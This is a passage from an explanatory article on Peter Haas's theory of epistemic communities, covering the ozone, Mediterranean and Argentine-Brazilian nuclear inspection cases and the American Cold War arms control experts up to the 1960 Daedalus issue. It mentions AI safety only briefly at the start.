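# Epistemic Communities, Cold War Arms Control Experts and AI Safety

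## What an epistemic community is, and the nuclear terms needed

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a practical policy aim. Scholars, mainly in international relations, use the term to explain how specialist knowledge reaches governments and sometimes changes their goals. A leading example is the group of American specialists who developed the theory of nuclear arms control in the 1950s and 1960s. A more recent candidate is the field of AI safety, which studies and tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including misuse and loss of human control.

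The concept grew out of the question of how leaders can know their country's interest when they do not understand a technical danger. The American political scientist Peter Haas (1992) asked roughly this question in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, and averting nuclear destruction was among his examples. Many theories of world politics instead assume that governments already know what they want and differ in how much power they have to get it.

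Missile defence shows why leaders may need expert advice even when they know what they want. A president in the 1960s who wanted to keep the country safe might favour building a shield against incoming missiles, since it would protect people. An adviser could reply that the rival would respond with more missiles, or would take the shield as a sign that the president meant to attack first and rely on it to survive the retaliation. Whether the shield would make the country safer depends on which account of cause and effect is right, and the president can't settle that by reflecting on the national interest. In Haas's view, leaders in this position need more than raw data or guesses about the other side's intentions. They need to understand how a process works and where each course of action is likely to lead, and the experts who explain this may end up shaping what the leaders want.

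### The four parts of the definition

Haas defines an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" who can also claim authority over the knowledge needed to make policy in that domain. The members may come from several disciplines, but they have four things in common.

Principled beliefs are the shared values that give the experts a reason to act. For example, a nuclear specialist might believe that preventing war between the superpowers matters more than gaining an edge over the rival, because war would be a catastrophe for both. That priority is a value judgment that can't be derived from physics or engineering.

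Causal beliefs are shared views about what produces a problem and which policies would change it. Members form them by studying the practices that lead to the problem, then use them to link possible actions to likely results. In a nuclear example, bombers parked in the open on a few airfields are easy for an enemy to destroy, so in a crisis their owner will feel pressure to use them before losing them. Dispersing or sheltering the bombers therefore makes war less likely, even if the number of bombs stays the same.

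Notions of validity are the community's own tests for deciding which claims count as knowledge. Dunlop's *Epistemic Communities*, a reply to a critic of Haas, gives debate, re-testing and peer review as examples. Members may later revise or drop the agreement these tests produce. This part of the definition is especially important in nuclear strategy. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so nobody could check a theory of how such wars start against past cases. The specialists had to settle among themselves how far to trust a mathematical model of a crisis, or a calculation of how many missiles would survive an attack.

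The policy enterprise is the shared practical aim to which the experts apply their knowledge. Haas presumes they do this because they believe it will improve human welfare. The nuclear specialists aimed to design weapons limits that both sides could accept and verify, and to persuade governments to negotiate them.

Dunlop reads Haas as treating causal beliefs and notions of validity as the essential features of an epistemic community. Haas expects members to withdraw their advice or suspend judgement if new data contradict their causal beliefs and their own tests cannot resolve the conflict, whereas an interest group would carry on. This criterion is demanding and awkward to apply, since a researcher has to find a case in which the evidence contradicted the experts' beliefs and then check how they responded. Haas allows for intense argument inside a community, provided that it leads towards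 a new consensus.

In the handbook chapter *Epistemic Communities*, Dunlop (2011) counted 638 articles, chapters and books that cited Haas's essay, and found that authors rarely identified a community by its four parts. More often they used "epistemic community" as a metaphor for any group of experts who advise on policy. By that loose usage, almost every technical field has an epistemic community, so saying that one exists explains very little.

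### Interest groups, professions and bureaucracies

To mark off the communities from other groups that take part in policy, Haas draws two grids. One sorts groups by whether their members share causal beliefs and whether they share principled beliefs. The other sorts them by whether they have an agreed body of knowledge and whether they have interests in common. Put together, the grids give this:

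| Group | Causal beliefs | Principled beliefs | Knowledge | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic communities | Shared | Shared | Agreed | Common |
| Disciplines and professions | Shared | Not shared | Agreed | Not common |
| Interest groups and social movements | Not shared | Shared | Disputed or absent | Common |
| Legislators and bureaucratic agencies | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Not common |

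Haas groups coalitions of bureaucratic agencies with legislators in the first grid, because their members share neither kind of belief, and with interest groups in the second, because allied agencies have a common interest.

He uses economics to illustrate the difference between a profession and an epistemic community. Economists are a profession because they have similar training and a stock of accepted knowledge, but they do not share a view of what governments ought to do with it. Keynesians, the followers of John Maynard Keynes who want governments to use spending and taxation to steady employment, may form an epistemic community within that profession because they also share commitments and work together on projects that follow from them. Physicists were similarly divided over nuclear testing. Hans Bethe and Edward Teller both worked on the wartime atomic bomb and could agree on what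 happens inside a nuclear explosion, but Bethe favoured a ban on nuclear tests and Teller opposed the one that governments signed in 1963. Physicists as a profession therefore could not advise on a test ban as a body, though a group of them could if they had the same values and the same view of what a ban would do.

Members of an interest group want the same outcome but don't need to agree on how the world works. M. J. Peterson's study of whaling, in the same special issue, includes all the types: cetologists (the biologists who study whales), whaling industry managers protecting their business, and a lobbying coalition of environmentalists. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, distinguishes these groups by motive. Idealism drives advocacy networks and self-interest drives multinational corporations, whereas an epistemic community's policy goals must come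 from its expert knowledge, and its experts lose their authority if officials suspect some other motive.

Bureaucracies work largely to preserve their missions and budgets. A member of an epistemic community may hold a post in a defence ministry and use the leverage that comes with it. Haas claims that such a person will act on the community's beliefs even when different advice would benefit the ministry or the person's own career. Because this is a claim about behaviour, a person's job title can't show whether it is true of them.

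### Where the term came from

*Episteme* is Greek for knowledge. In the 1960s, the French philosopher Michel Foucault used the word for the framework of assumptions that determines what can count as knowledge in a given age. Cross credits the sociologist Burkart Holzner with the first use of "epistemic community", in 1968. *Introduction* (Meyer and Molyneux-Hodgson 2010) quotes a 1979 definition by Holzner and John Marx, who applied the term to working groups that put epistemic criteria ahead of their other interests. Faith in the scientific method as the way to reach the truth held such a group together. Peter Haas thought this bond was too weak. People can trust the scientific method equally and still read ambiguous data in opposite ways, so he required members to agree on particular truths, or on particular forms of knowledge and their use.

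The term entered international relations through Ernst Haas, Peter's father, and his student John Ruggie. In 1975 the two of them edited a special issue of *International Organization* on technology, and there Ruggie borrowed Foucault's word for a dominant way of seeing social reality, made up of shared symbols and expectations. An epistemic community, for Ruggie, was the set of roles that grows up around such an outlook. It could arise from a position in a bureaucracy as easily as from technical training, which makes his concept a good deal wider than the 1992 one. Adler and Sikkink, in *What Made John Ruggie's World Transformation Theory and Practice Hang Together*, describe the later change as a move from structure to agency. Ruggie was interested in the outlook itself, while the 1992 authors followed the people who carried ideas into government. (Emanuel Adler was one of those authors,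 and wrote the study of nuclear arms control.)

Ernst Haas and his son Peter also differed over who gets to check the experts. Ernst expected a community to submit its beliefs to tests that outsiders also accept. Peter was more sceptical that such generally valid tests exist, and accepted tests internal to the group. He conceded that outsiders might not be able to identify the experts' validity claims, let alone evaluate them. This is a large concession for nuclear strategy, where the decisive test would have been a nuclear war.

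Because shared beliefs define the community, its members need not be natural scientists. They can be social scientists, or come from any profession with a strong enough claim to knowledge that society values. Cross complains that students of the subject often assume members must be natural scientists, because they have met the concept mostly in studies of environmental science and economics. A community can also be national. Haas gives the example of the American and Soviet arms control experts in Adler's study, with each group trying mainly to influence its own government. A national community can become transnational as its ideas spread through conferences, journals, joint research and informal contacts, and Haas expects a transnational one to have a more intense and lasting influence. He considers a community transnational when people in different countries collaborate on the same policy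 agenda with no material interest tying them together.

National epistemic communities do not always bring governments closer together. Dunlop found that experts in the European Union and the United States interpreted the same evidence on growth hormones in cattle differently, and that their interpretations served to justify different policies.

### Deterrence, stability and arms control

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to attack by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, because neither superpower could count on stopping a large attack once it had begun.

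Whether the threat is believable depends on which weapons would survive an attack. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. A second strike is retaliation with the forces that survive. Deterrence depends on the ability to deliver a second strike, so a larger arsenal does not always deter better. A few submarines that nobody can find may deter an enemy more than many missiles that it could destroy on the ground, which may even invite attack.

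Suppose, as an invented example, that each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles in underground silos, and that an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. An attacker who fires everything destroys 500 missiles and has none left to face the other 500, so striking first is foolish. If each missile carries three warheads instead, the attacker can target all 1,000 silos with 2,000 warheads. That takes 667 missiles and leaves 333 in reserve against an enemy who has almost nothing. Both sides know that whoever fires first wins, even though their forces start out equal.

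Strategic stability means that neither side gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. Only the first of the two imaginary worlds is stable in a crisis.

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) is a defence against incoming missiles, but a modest ABM system also favours the side that attacks first, in a less obvious way. A system that can stop 80 warheads is nearly useless against an attack with 1,000, but it would stop most of the 100 that a damaged enemy could send back. The rival is likely to respond by building more missiles to be sure of getting through. An adviser who reasons this way will tell a government to leave its own cities undefended if the other side does the same. The view that defences have these effects is a causal belief in Haas's sense, and some leaders doubted it.

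Arms control consists of limits on weapons that rivals agree to in order to make war less likely or less destructive, without necessarily reducing arsenals. Disarmament is the reduction or abolition of weapons as an end in itself. For example, a supporter of disarmament wants missile submarines scrapped, while a supporter of arms control may be glad that both sides have them, because when both forces can survive an attack, neither side has a reason to rush to strike first.

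The main American and Soviet agreements of the period fall within nine years:

- **1963:** In June, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct communications link, the hotline. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but permits them underground.
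- **1968:** The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and all parties promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament.
- **1972:** In May Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first results of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which had begun in 1969. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites with at most 100 interceptors apiece. The accompanying Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years and set no limit on how many warheads each missile could carry.

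## The case that experts change what states want

Haas accepts that governments bargain, but he thinks experts can change what leaders decide to bargain for. In his account, states try to reduce their uncertainty as well as to gain power and wealth, so someone who can reduce a government's uncertainty may alter its goals without having any votes, money or soldiers to offer. The agreements of 1963 to 1972 look like ordinary bargains, in which each government gave up something it wanted less for something it wanted more, but on Haas's account experts could have influenced what each government wanted before the bargaining began.

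He and his colleagues developed the idea mostly by studying subjects other than nuclear arms control. The 1992 special issue includes a nuclear case, but it also covers trade in services, whaling, the ozone layer, food aid, banking regulation and the planning of the postwar economy. Several of these cases are useful because they involved many governments, which a researcher can compare. Only two governments mattered much in the nuclear case, and researchers can't observe how the Cold War would have gone with different advisers.

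### From a shock to a settled policy

Haas breaks the mechanism into uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation.

Haas takes his definition of uncertainty from the political scientist Alexander George. Leaders are uncertain when they lack adequate information about their situation, or the general knowledge needed to judge where different actions might lead. Uncertainty is worse in foreign affairs, because a government's success depends on what other governments choose, and it can only partly estimate the consequences of its own actions. Leaders don't always notice how little they understand. Haas thinks they often change their habits and look for help only after a crisis or shock, though experts can cause the shock themselves by publishing a finding that reaches the newspapers.

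After a shock, leaders may no longer know who their allies are or which strategy will keep them in power, so political calculation gives them less guidance than usual. Standing procedures may also stop working. Haas's contributors disagree about what leaders do next. Some, drawing on the study of organisations, expect leaders to look for credible technical advice and defer to it. Others expect them to defer only when the advice serves ends they already have and wins them supporters. Haas answers that leaders may not know which course serves those ends, and then have a selfish reason to listen. Experts can therefore influence even cynical politicians if those politicians are unsure what to do.

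The experts then interpret the problem, explaining how it works and what belongs to it. Sometimes they tell leaders what the national interest is, and sometimes they point out which features of an issue matter and leave leaders to deduce their interests. The ozone layer, a band of gas seven to fifteen miles up, shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation. In 1960 hardly any politician had reason to think about it. Once chemists had argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it, a government had an interest in protecting it that it had not known about and that ran against the wishes of its chemical industry. Haas asks here whether experts have influence and leaves open whether their advice is correct.

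Haas expects some experts to keep this influence after the crisis by staying on in advisory bodies, regulatory agencies and the secretariats of international organisations, where they can decide which new ideas are considered. The number of places where they could work grew quickly after the Second World War. Around 1950, 70 independent countries had about 850 ministries between them, and by 1975, 140 countries had 2,500. The American government employed nearly twice as many scientific and technical staff in 1983 as in 1954.

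Once the experts' views are written into the rules, bureaucratic inertia keeps them there. Haas cites the Norwegian oil ministry, which in the 1970s reused its earlier tanker safety regulations for offshore rigs. Organisations seldom reopen old choices without a reason, so he expects an established group of experts to keep its place until a later crisis casts doubt on its ability to advise.

Leaders who accept the experts' view may then influence other governments. Adler and Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program*, the conclusion to the special issue, describe the whole process as a kind of evolution. Experts produce new policies, carry them from country to country (diffusion) and help along the political process in which leaders adopt some and drop others (selection). Adler and Haas add that cooperation may depend on how far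 states use their power to support practices the experts helped create, so power still determines which policies survive.

### What leaders get from experts

Haas lists four services an epistemic community can offer. Members can explain cause and effect, including who is likely to gain or lose from a decision, as they did in the debate over banning CFCs. They can show how one issue affects another, which matters when a solution in one field causes harm in another. Some substitutes for CFCs, for example, spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Members can also help a state, or a faction within it, define its interests. Finally, they can help formulate policy by working out the details, foreseeing where interests will clash and building a coalition to support the result.

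Leaders may use these services in ways that the experts would not choose. The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Haas cites, thinks that decision makers can usually list the possible outcomes of a choice but can't attach probabilities to them. An expert could supply those probabilities. A minister can also use the expert's figures to justify waiting, so that a successor has to make the decision and take the blame.

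Haas makes a larger concession about the fourth service. Some leaders ask for advice to justify a policy they have already chosen for political reasons, and they can spread the blame to the experts if it fails. Experts in this position may only fill in the details, though Haas adds that they sometimes pull the policy towards goals the leaders had not intended. Either way, when a government consults experts and then follows their advice, that is poor evidence of their influence, since it might have done the same without them.

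Experts can also have influence that leaves few traces, and a historian who reads only the minutes of the meeting where the leader decides will miss it. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". If the specialists agree that an option can't work, it may never reach the leader, who then chooses freely from a list the specialists have shortened.

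### How to look for influence

Haas proposes a method he calls "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher first identifies the community's members, whose names tend to recur on the lists of delegates to intergovernmental meetings and among the people who draft background reports or brief diplomats. The researcher then establishes what they believe from their early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches, biographies and interviews. In fields that rely on mathematical models, a neater test of membership is whether people's models contain the same key variables and the same equations linking them.

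The researcher then traces what the members did and tries to show their effect on decision makers at several points in time. This includes identifying the credible alternatives that their influence ruled out and looking for other explanations of what the leaders did. Haas also recommends comparing countries and organisations in which the community was active with others in which it was not, and comparing the same government before, during and after the community's active period.

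Each comparison guards against a different mistake. If governments without any such advisers adopted the same policy at the same time, the advisers were probably not the cause. If a government had the policy before its experts arrived, they can't have caused it. If it dropped the policy when they left, it had never accepted their ideas as its own.

Both comparisons could suggest that experts changed what governments wanted even if they had not, because governments choose their experts. A government that already leans towards controlling pollution is more likely to hire ecologists, so the ministries with the strictest rules would tend to employ them anyway. Stronger evidence would come from a government that opposed a policy, acquired the experts for some unrelated reason and then changed its mind.

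Few scholars have tried to do all this. Dunlop's review of two decades of work found relatively few studies that explicitly tested or developed the theory. Haas himself reports that earlier studies of scientists in American policy had found only slight and passing effects. Work on international cooperation in technical fields had found governments as unwilling to give up autonomy there as in security.

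### The Mediterranean plan

Haas first applied the approach to pollution in the Mediterranean. In the mid-1970s the surrounding states, with the help of the United Nations Environment Programme, agreed on a Mediterranean Action Plan. The first protocols, in 1976, covered dumping from ships and aircraft and emergencies such as oil spills. A 1980 protocol covered pollution from the land, which was harder to agree on because it concerned each country's own factories and sewers.

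Haas's *Do Regimes Matter?* (1989) argues that governments complied with the plan because it strengthened a group of experts, who were then able to turn their governments towards new objectives. Because these experts worked together across borders, national policies began to converge. Haas counted experts as members of this epistemic community only if they held its full set of beliefs. He therefore left out several groups of natural scientists who had allied themselves with the ecologists at its centre and shared some of their causal beliefs and policy concerns.

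Governments set up the plan, which strengthened the experts' position, and the experts then changed what governments did. This sequence is good evidence for institutionalisation, the last part of Haas's mechanism, but weaker evidence that experts made governments want to cooperate in the first place. Frantzi and Lovett, in *Is Science the Driving Force in the Operation of Environmental Regimes?*, similarly separate the plan's emergence, which the theory attributes largely to scientists, from its later operation, which they think needs a separate test.

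Persuasion was also not the only reason the programme won support. Adler and Haas observe that the ecologists included enough in it for other groups to benefit from supporting it. Those groups could therefore have backed it without changing their minds about the sea.

### The ozone layer

The ozone case is the best known and most disputed in the special issue. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorine from CFCs was destroying ozone in the stratosphere. In 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported large ozone losses over Antarctica. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, and ninety-three countries agreed in June 1990 to ban them.

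For *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), his article in the special issue, Haas conducted more than thirty-five interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, and read files from the State Department and the United Nations Environment Programme. He concluded that a transnational community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers had gathered the evidence, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Its members affected the timing and strictness of the controls, partly by persuading individuals and partly by capturing the channels through which decisions passed. They had their most important success with the United States and with DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs. When those two changed position, they changed the circumstances in which other governments and firms had to decide.

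That last step makes shared knowledge look less important to the result. A government that tightened its rules because Washington and DuPont had changed course may have learned nothing about chlorine. Haas allows for this, since he expects converted states to influence others, but the experts may have changed the beliefs of only a few governments, with American power accounting for much of the remaining change in policy.

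Another difficulty is that the community may have included people who made policy. A chart from UCLouvain, *The Epistemic Community for the Protection of the Ozone Layer According to Peter Haas*, lists scientists including Molina, Rowland and Farman, along with two State Department officials, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick. Benedick was the chief American negotiator. If the people who made American policy were members of the community, then the community influenced American policy more or less by definition. To avoid this circularity, Haas needs to show when and how the officials came to share the scientists' beliefs, and that they did not simply find those beliefs convenient.

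Better evidence comes from atmospheric scientists who worked for industry. Haas reports that they kept to their scientific beliefs even when these conflicted with their company's immediate economic needs. This is hard to explain by bureaucratic or commercial interest alone.

The main reply to Haas is by the political scientist Karen Litfin. Her book *Ozone Discourses* (1994) gives a central place to "knowledge brokers", intermediaries who present scientists' work to policymakers. According to India Environment Portal's review of the book, *Science Backs the Politically Correct*, Litfin argues that knowledge and power shape each other, that the power of competing bodies of knowledge decided the ozone negotiations, and that the expert-community approach therefore gives only part of the picture. On this view, the scientists' agreement matters less than how their shared conclusions were framed.

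Some details in Haas's own notes support Litfin's argument. The models of the stratosphere projected ozone levels over a hundred years and were very sensitive to the assumed growth of emissions. If emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year, the predicted damage to public health was 90 per cent greater than if they grew by 1.2 per cent. Even if chemists agreed about every reaction in the model, officials would still have to choose which of the two figures to show a minister.

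The dates also fit Litfin's account. In October 1987 Michael McElroy, a Harvard atmospheric physicist whom Haas counts as a member of the community, told Congress that there was no longer any reason to doubt that industrial chlorine was largely responsible for the Antarctic ozone losses. Negotiators had finished the treaty the month before, while scientists were still working out the cause of those losses, which were the most alarming evidence.

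However, the brokers had thirteen years of chemistry to draw on, and without it they would probably have had little to frame. American and international agencies had published a three-volume assessment of the science in 1986, and the case that CFCs threaten ozone in general did not depend on explaining the hole over Antarctica.

Haas and Litfin disagree about whether the same science could have led to quite different policies in other hands. To some extent it did. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while the European Community settled in 1980 for a 30 per cent cut in their use, although both had access to the same journals. Litfin would attribute the difference to framing, and Haas could say that the epistemic community had better access to government in Washington. Deciding between them would require finding out what particular officials read and who gave it to them. The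 ozone case is therefore better evidence that experts were necessary than that their consensus was enough.

Grundmann (1998), in *The Strange Success of the Montreal Protocol*, argues that neither the expert consensus nor a chemical firm's search for profits was a sufficient cause, and prefers to follow the events themselves. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, emphasises technology, arguing that companies had a central role because the solution was largely technical. Falkner grants that the usual story, in which governments set standards and firms adapt, is partly true.

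### Inspectors in Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil were once rivals whose nuclear programmes worried their neighbours and each other. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, known as ABACC, to inspect each other's nuclear materials. This case is the closest to the superpowers' problem of any outside the special issue, because each country had to let a rival look inside its nuclear plants.

Kutchesfahani (2010), in *Politics and the Bomb*, a doctoral thesis on experts and nuclear non-proliferation, applied the theory to the agency. An article in Nuclear Engineering International gives a similar explanation and more of the history. A community of scientific experts helped to create the agency, and that community grew out of a looser one that had begun to form between 1965 and 1980. The two countries then signed a series of cooperation agreements over eleven years, all based on a shared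 belief in regional peace and cooperation.

The timing fits Haas's theory, because the first signs of a community come before the agreements. It also somewhat weakens the obvious rival explanation, that civilian governments replaced the generals in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985 and wanted better relations. The two countries signed their first nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, when generals still ruled both. But the generals may have had their own reasons, and civilian leaders may have made mutual inspection possible. The theory needs evidence that officials who had not wanted inspections came to want them because of what the experts told them. Besides, a belief in regional peace is a value, and many diplomats with no technical training shared it.

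Kutchesfahani's thesis and later book, both titled *Politics and the Bomb*, also cover a second case, the American Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons after 1991. Both cases ended in success. Studying only agreements that experts helped bring about can show how experts work when they succeed, but not how often equally active experts failed.

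Institutionalisation, at least, is easy to see in the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), whose inspections had continued through several changes of president in both countries by 2016. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) judged that, over 25 years, ABACC had been indispensable in building confidence that the two countries' nuclear programmes were peaceful.

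### Where politics leaves experts little room

Ikenberry (1992), in *A World Economy Restored*, examined the British and American economists who helped plan the postwar economy. Haas included the study in the special issue partly because he considers it a limiting case for the theory. He concludes from it that experts could agree only in areas "removed from the political whirl". He also concludes, from this study and earlier ones, that networks of specialists influence the form a policy takes, but that how far states do what the specialists prefer still depends heavily on the distribution of power among states.

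Britain and the United States disagreed about trade throughout the Second World War, because Britain wanted to keep its empire's preferential tariffs and the Americans wanted them gone. The international monetary system was a more technical subject, and fewer organised interests were watching it. Economists from the two countries worked out much of the monetary plan that governments adopted at Bretton Woods in 1944.

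This ought to make Haas's readers cautious about applying his argument to nuclear weapons, which were about as central to power politics as any subject could be. If experts have room to act only where politicians are not paying attention, they should have had very little in arms control. But other conditions may have given them more. Secrecy kept most legislators and voters away from the details of nuclear strategy, few people understood those details, and no general could claim to know better from experience, because none had fought a nuclear war.

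### What the theory predicts

Haas expects experts to have most influence when leaders face an issue for the first time and have no strong views about it. He expects leaders to seek more expert advice after failed policies, crises and unforeseen events. He also predicts that governments in which members of the epistemic community hold posts will change policy earlier, or change it more, than governments in which they do not. Finally, he expects cooperation to continue after the balance of power that first supported it has shifted.

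The details of the policy matter as much as the fact that governments agreed. If experts shaped an agreement, it should contain measures that follow from their causal beliefs, including some that no powerful government or industry had asked for. A failure to agree can also fit the theory. Haas reports that in talks on international commodity arrangements, new knowledge led to a consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt to coordinate policy collapsed.

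Haas later narrowed the claim in an article with his father, *Learning to Learn* (Haas and Haas 1995). They distinguish learning, in which policymakers use agreed expert knowledge to change their policies, from adaptation, in which an organisation alters its routines without reconsidering its beliefs about cause and effect. They found that learning was rare in international organisations and adaptation was common. For an organisation to learn, a coalition of its leading states has to take up the experts' ideas, and the votes of many weak states are not enough. Even then, they expected an international order built on such learning to be stable for perhaps a decade, because people rarely keep agreeing on knowledge once it spreads beyond those who produced it.

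It would count against the theory if governments adopted the same policy at the same time whether or not they had the experts, or if a leader had settled on a goal beforehand and then looked for specialists to endorse it. It would also be hard to credit the experts with much influence if a government's policy followed every change in its power or commercial interests while the same experts stayed in the same posts saying the same things.

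Disagreement among experts is a less clear-cut test. Haas thinks that when the evidence is ambiguous and the specialists split into factions, politics tends to settle the issue. Dunlop cites a study that found a "counter-epistemic community" in South Africa with its own account of AIDS and radically different policies, so the government could choose between two sets of advisers. Haas and Haas allow that rival bodies of knowledge can sometimes help by making officials think about why earlier programmes failed. But if both consensus and conflict among experts can produce learning, a researcher has to say beforehand which one the theory requires in a given case.

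The hardest prediction to test is that members will withdraw from the debate if anomalies undermine their causal beliefs. Haas supports the idea that specialists put evidence first with two examples. C. Everett Koop, the American surgeon general, personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it on medical grounds. A Catholic priest trained in carbon dating offered evidence that the Turin shroud was not Christ's. Both men resisted influences from outside their expertise, but Haas's claim is about experts who have to give up a scientific theory on which they built their policy advice, and neither man had to do that.

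The claim may also be impossible to disprove. If a group keeps giving the same advice after the evidence turns against it, a defender of the theory can say that the group was always an interest group. To prevent this, a researcher would have to specify who the members are and what would count as an anomaly before looking at how they behaved.

The ozone scientists came close to such a test in 1985, because their models had not predicted the hole over Antarctica. They re-examined the chemistry rather than withdraw, and many of them called for stricter controls. Haas can easily answer that the surprise cast doubt on the models but not on the belief that chlorine destroys ozone. A better test would be a discovery that the danger was much smaller than the experts had told governments, made while their jobs and reputations depended on that danger.

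## The American arms control experts as the model case

Haas concluded from the case of the postwar economists that experts can agree only on matters well away from politics. Nuclear weapons were always a political matter, so a success there would be significant evidence against that limit. In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), the special issue's study of nuclear weapons, Emanuel Adler argues that a group of American specialists did succeed. They worked out the theory of arms control, the American government adopted it as a basis for negotiating with Moscow, and it became the starting point for the ABM Treaty of 1972.

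In Adler's account, presidents had no nuclear war to learn from, so they based their expectations of one, and of attempts to control it, on abstract models built by only a few people.

Adler traces ideas from these people to the treaty using an evolutionary framework, partly inspired by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how concepts change. Units of variation are the competing ideas, and innovation is the production of a new one. Selection by political leaders and diffusion to other countries follow. Units of effective modification are, roughly, whatever has changed by the end, here the expectations and rules that the superpowers came to share. A sceptic can use the framework too, because it separates the stages. Proof that an expert thought of an idea first is evidence only about innovation, and a president may still have adopted the idea because it was cheap.

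Leaders can select only if they have alternatives, and American leaders had several. In 1946 William Borden published a book that treated nuclear wars as winnable and recommended aiming at the enemy's forces and building defences. In the same year Bernard Brodie wrote that from then on the military's main purpose must be to avert wars. Other groups wanted to abolish nuclear weapons or put them under a world government. Adler considers the communities that followed Borden's and Brodie's thinking the two most influential in the nuclear debate, and the arms controllers belonged to Brodie's. A president who disliked their advice could therefore get opposing advice from other qualified people.

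### Two diagnoses, one set of measures

The arms control community was an alliance of two factions. One believed that nations come into conflict because their interests clash, which makes weapons more a symptom than a cause. The other believed that weapons were a serious cause of tension and that reducing them would ease it. Adler found that almost no one in either faction rejected the other's practical recommendations.

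People who disagreed about disarmament could still support the same arms control measures. Someone who expected the rivalry to last for decades would want forces that nobody was tempted to attack, and someone who hoped to scrap the missiles one day would need the world to survive until then. Both could support a test ban, a direct line between Washington and Moscow or a limit on missile defences. The physicist Leo Szilard appealed for a truce rather than a peace as early as 1949, and scientists who favoured disarmament later agreed to support arms control as a temporary measure.

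By Haas's definition, though, members of an epistemic community share beliefs about what causes the problem, and these experts disagreed about why nations arm. They did share a narrower belief that vulnerable forces and hurried decisions make war more likely. Adler uses the case partly to test how much coherence a community needs, and he counts several factions as one community if they have common ground against the same rivals. That seems reasonable, but such an alliance may last only as long as the measures under discussion suit both explanations of why nations arm.

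### RAND, the White House and Cambridge

The narrower belief owed most to the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. There the mathematician Albert Wohlstetter led studies of how easily an enemy could destroy American bombers and, later, missiles. Economists at RAND also used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their detached manner offended many readers, and several books in the 1960s attacked them for it.

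Many of the physicists came to arms control by another route, working in the wartime laboratories and then joining the summer studies that the armed services organised. In one of these, Project Charles, twenty or more physicists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) concluded that a defence against Soviet bombers was feasible and that the United States should begin it promptly.

Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who had been working on defence, came to the opposite conclusion in 1957 as staff director of the Gaither study, an official review of how to protect the country. He later wrote that the study had convinced him that "it was not really feasible to protect the American people" in a global nuclear war, however large the effort. The threat had changed by then, because a few hydrogen bombs could do more damage than a fleet of the older bombers. Even so, his change of mind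 fits Haas's picture of experts who follow the findings of their own studies.

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, President Eisenhower brought a group of scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Wiesner, Hans Bethe and the physicist Herbert York were among its first eighteen members. Eisenhower already believed that nuclear war would be a catastrophe. "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets," he said of the idea. But he lacked a programme that followed from that belief.

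He could not have got this idea from the generals. Most of them found the new theories odd, according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes. The theories seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps avoid targeting Soviet forces and leave its own cities undefended, even if it became able to defend them. This is good evidence that the ideas did not simply express the interests of the armed services, although one of them was paying for much of the research.

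From about 1958, academics around Harvard and MIT met in seminars on limiting arms and found almost nothing written on the subject. Wiesner thought secrecy was not the reason, since even the classified literature contained little about it. If he was right, the specialists were doing more than providing scholarly justification for a policy that officials already had.

### The handbook of 1960

The seminars encouraged the journal *Daedalus* to fill the gap with a special issue, *Arms Control* (1960). Its editor, the physicist Gerald Holton, wrote that the field had at last gone "beyond critical", like a nuclear reaction that sustains itself. In May 1960, most of the contributors spent two days debating the drafts with about forty other people. A book edition followed in early 1961, and a printing of 20,000 copies sold out. In *Arms Control, Disarmament and National Security*, the journal's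 publisher, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, reports that President Kennedy later called the issue the "Bible" on the subject.

The *Daedalus* issue published people who disagreed about a great deal, including the strategist Herman Kahn, Edward Teller, and the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who argued for unilateral disarmament. Paul Nitze, an influential official under Truman, and Wohlstetter both attended the May conference and later campaigned for missile defence. The issue is therefore better evidence of a common vocabulary than of common beliefs.

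The economist Thomas Schelling gave the clearest statement of the new theory in it, in his essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, which the journal reprinted in 2005. Official policy still treated any limit on weapons as a step towards having none. Schelling wanted to judge each measure by whether it made a surprise attack less tempting, and he thought the answer would rarely depend on whether it meant more weapons or fewer. Arms control might even cost more than an arms race. A missile that could hit only cities had the merit that it could not be used to disarm the enemy, and two such forces facing each other resembled an exchange of hostages.

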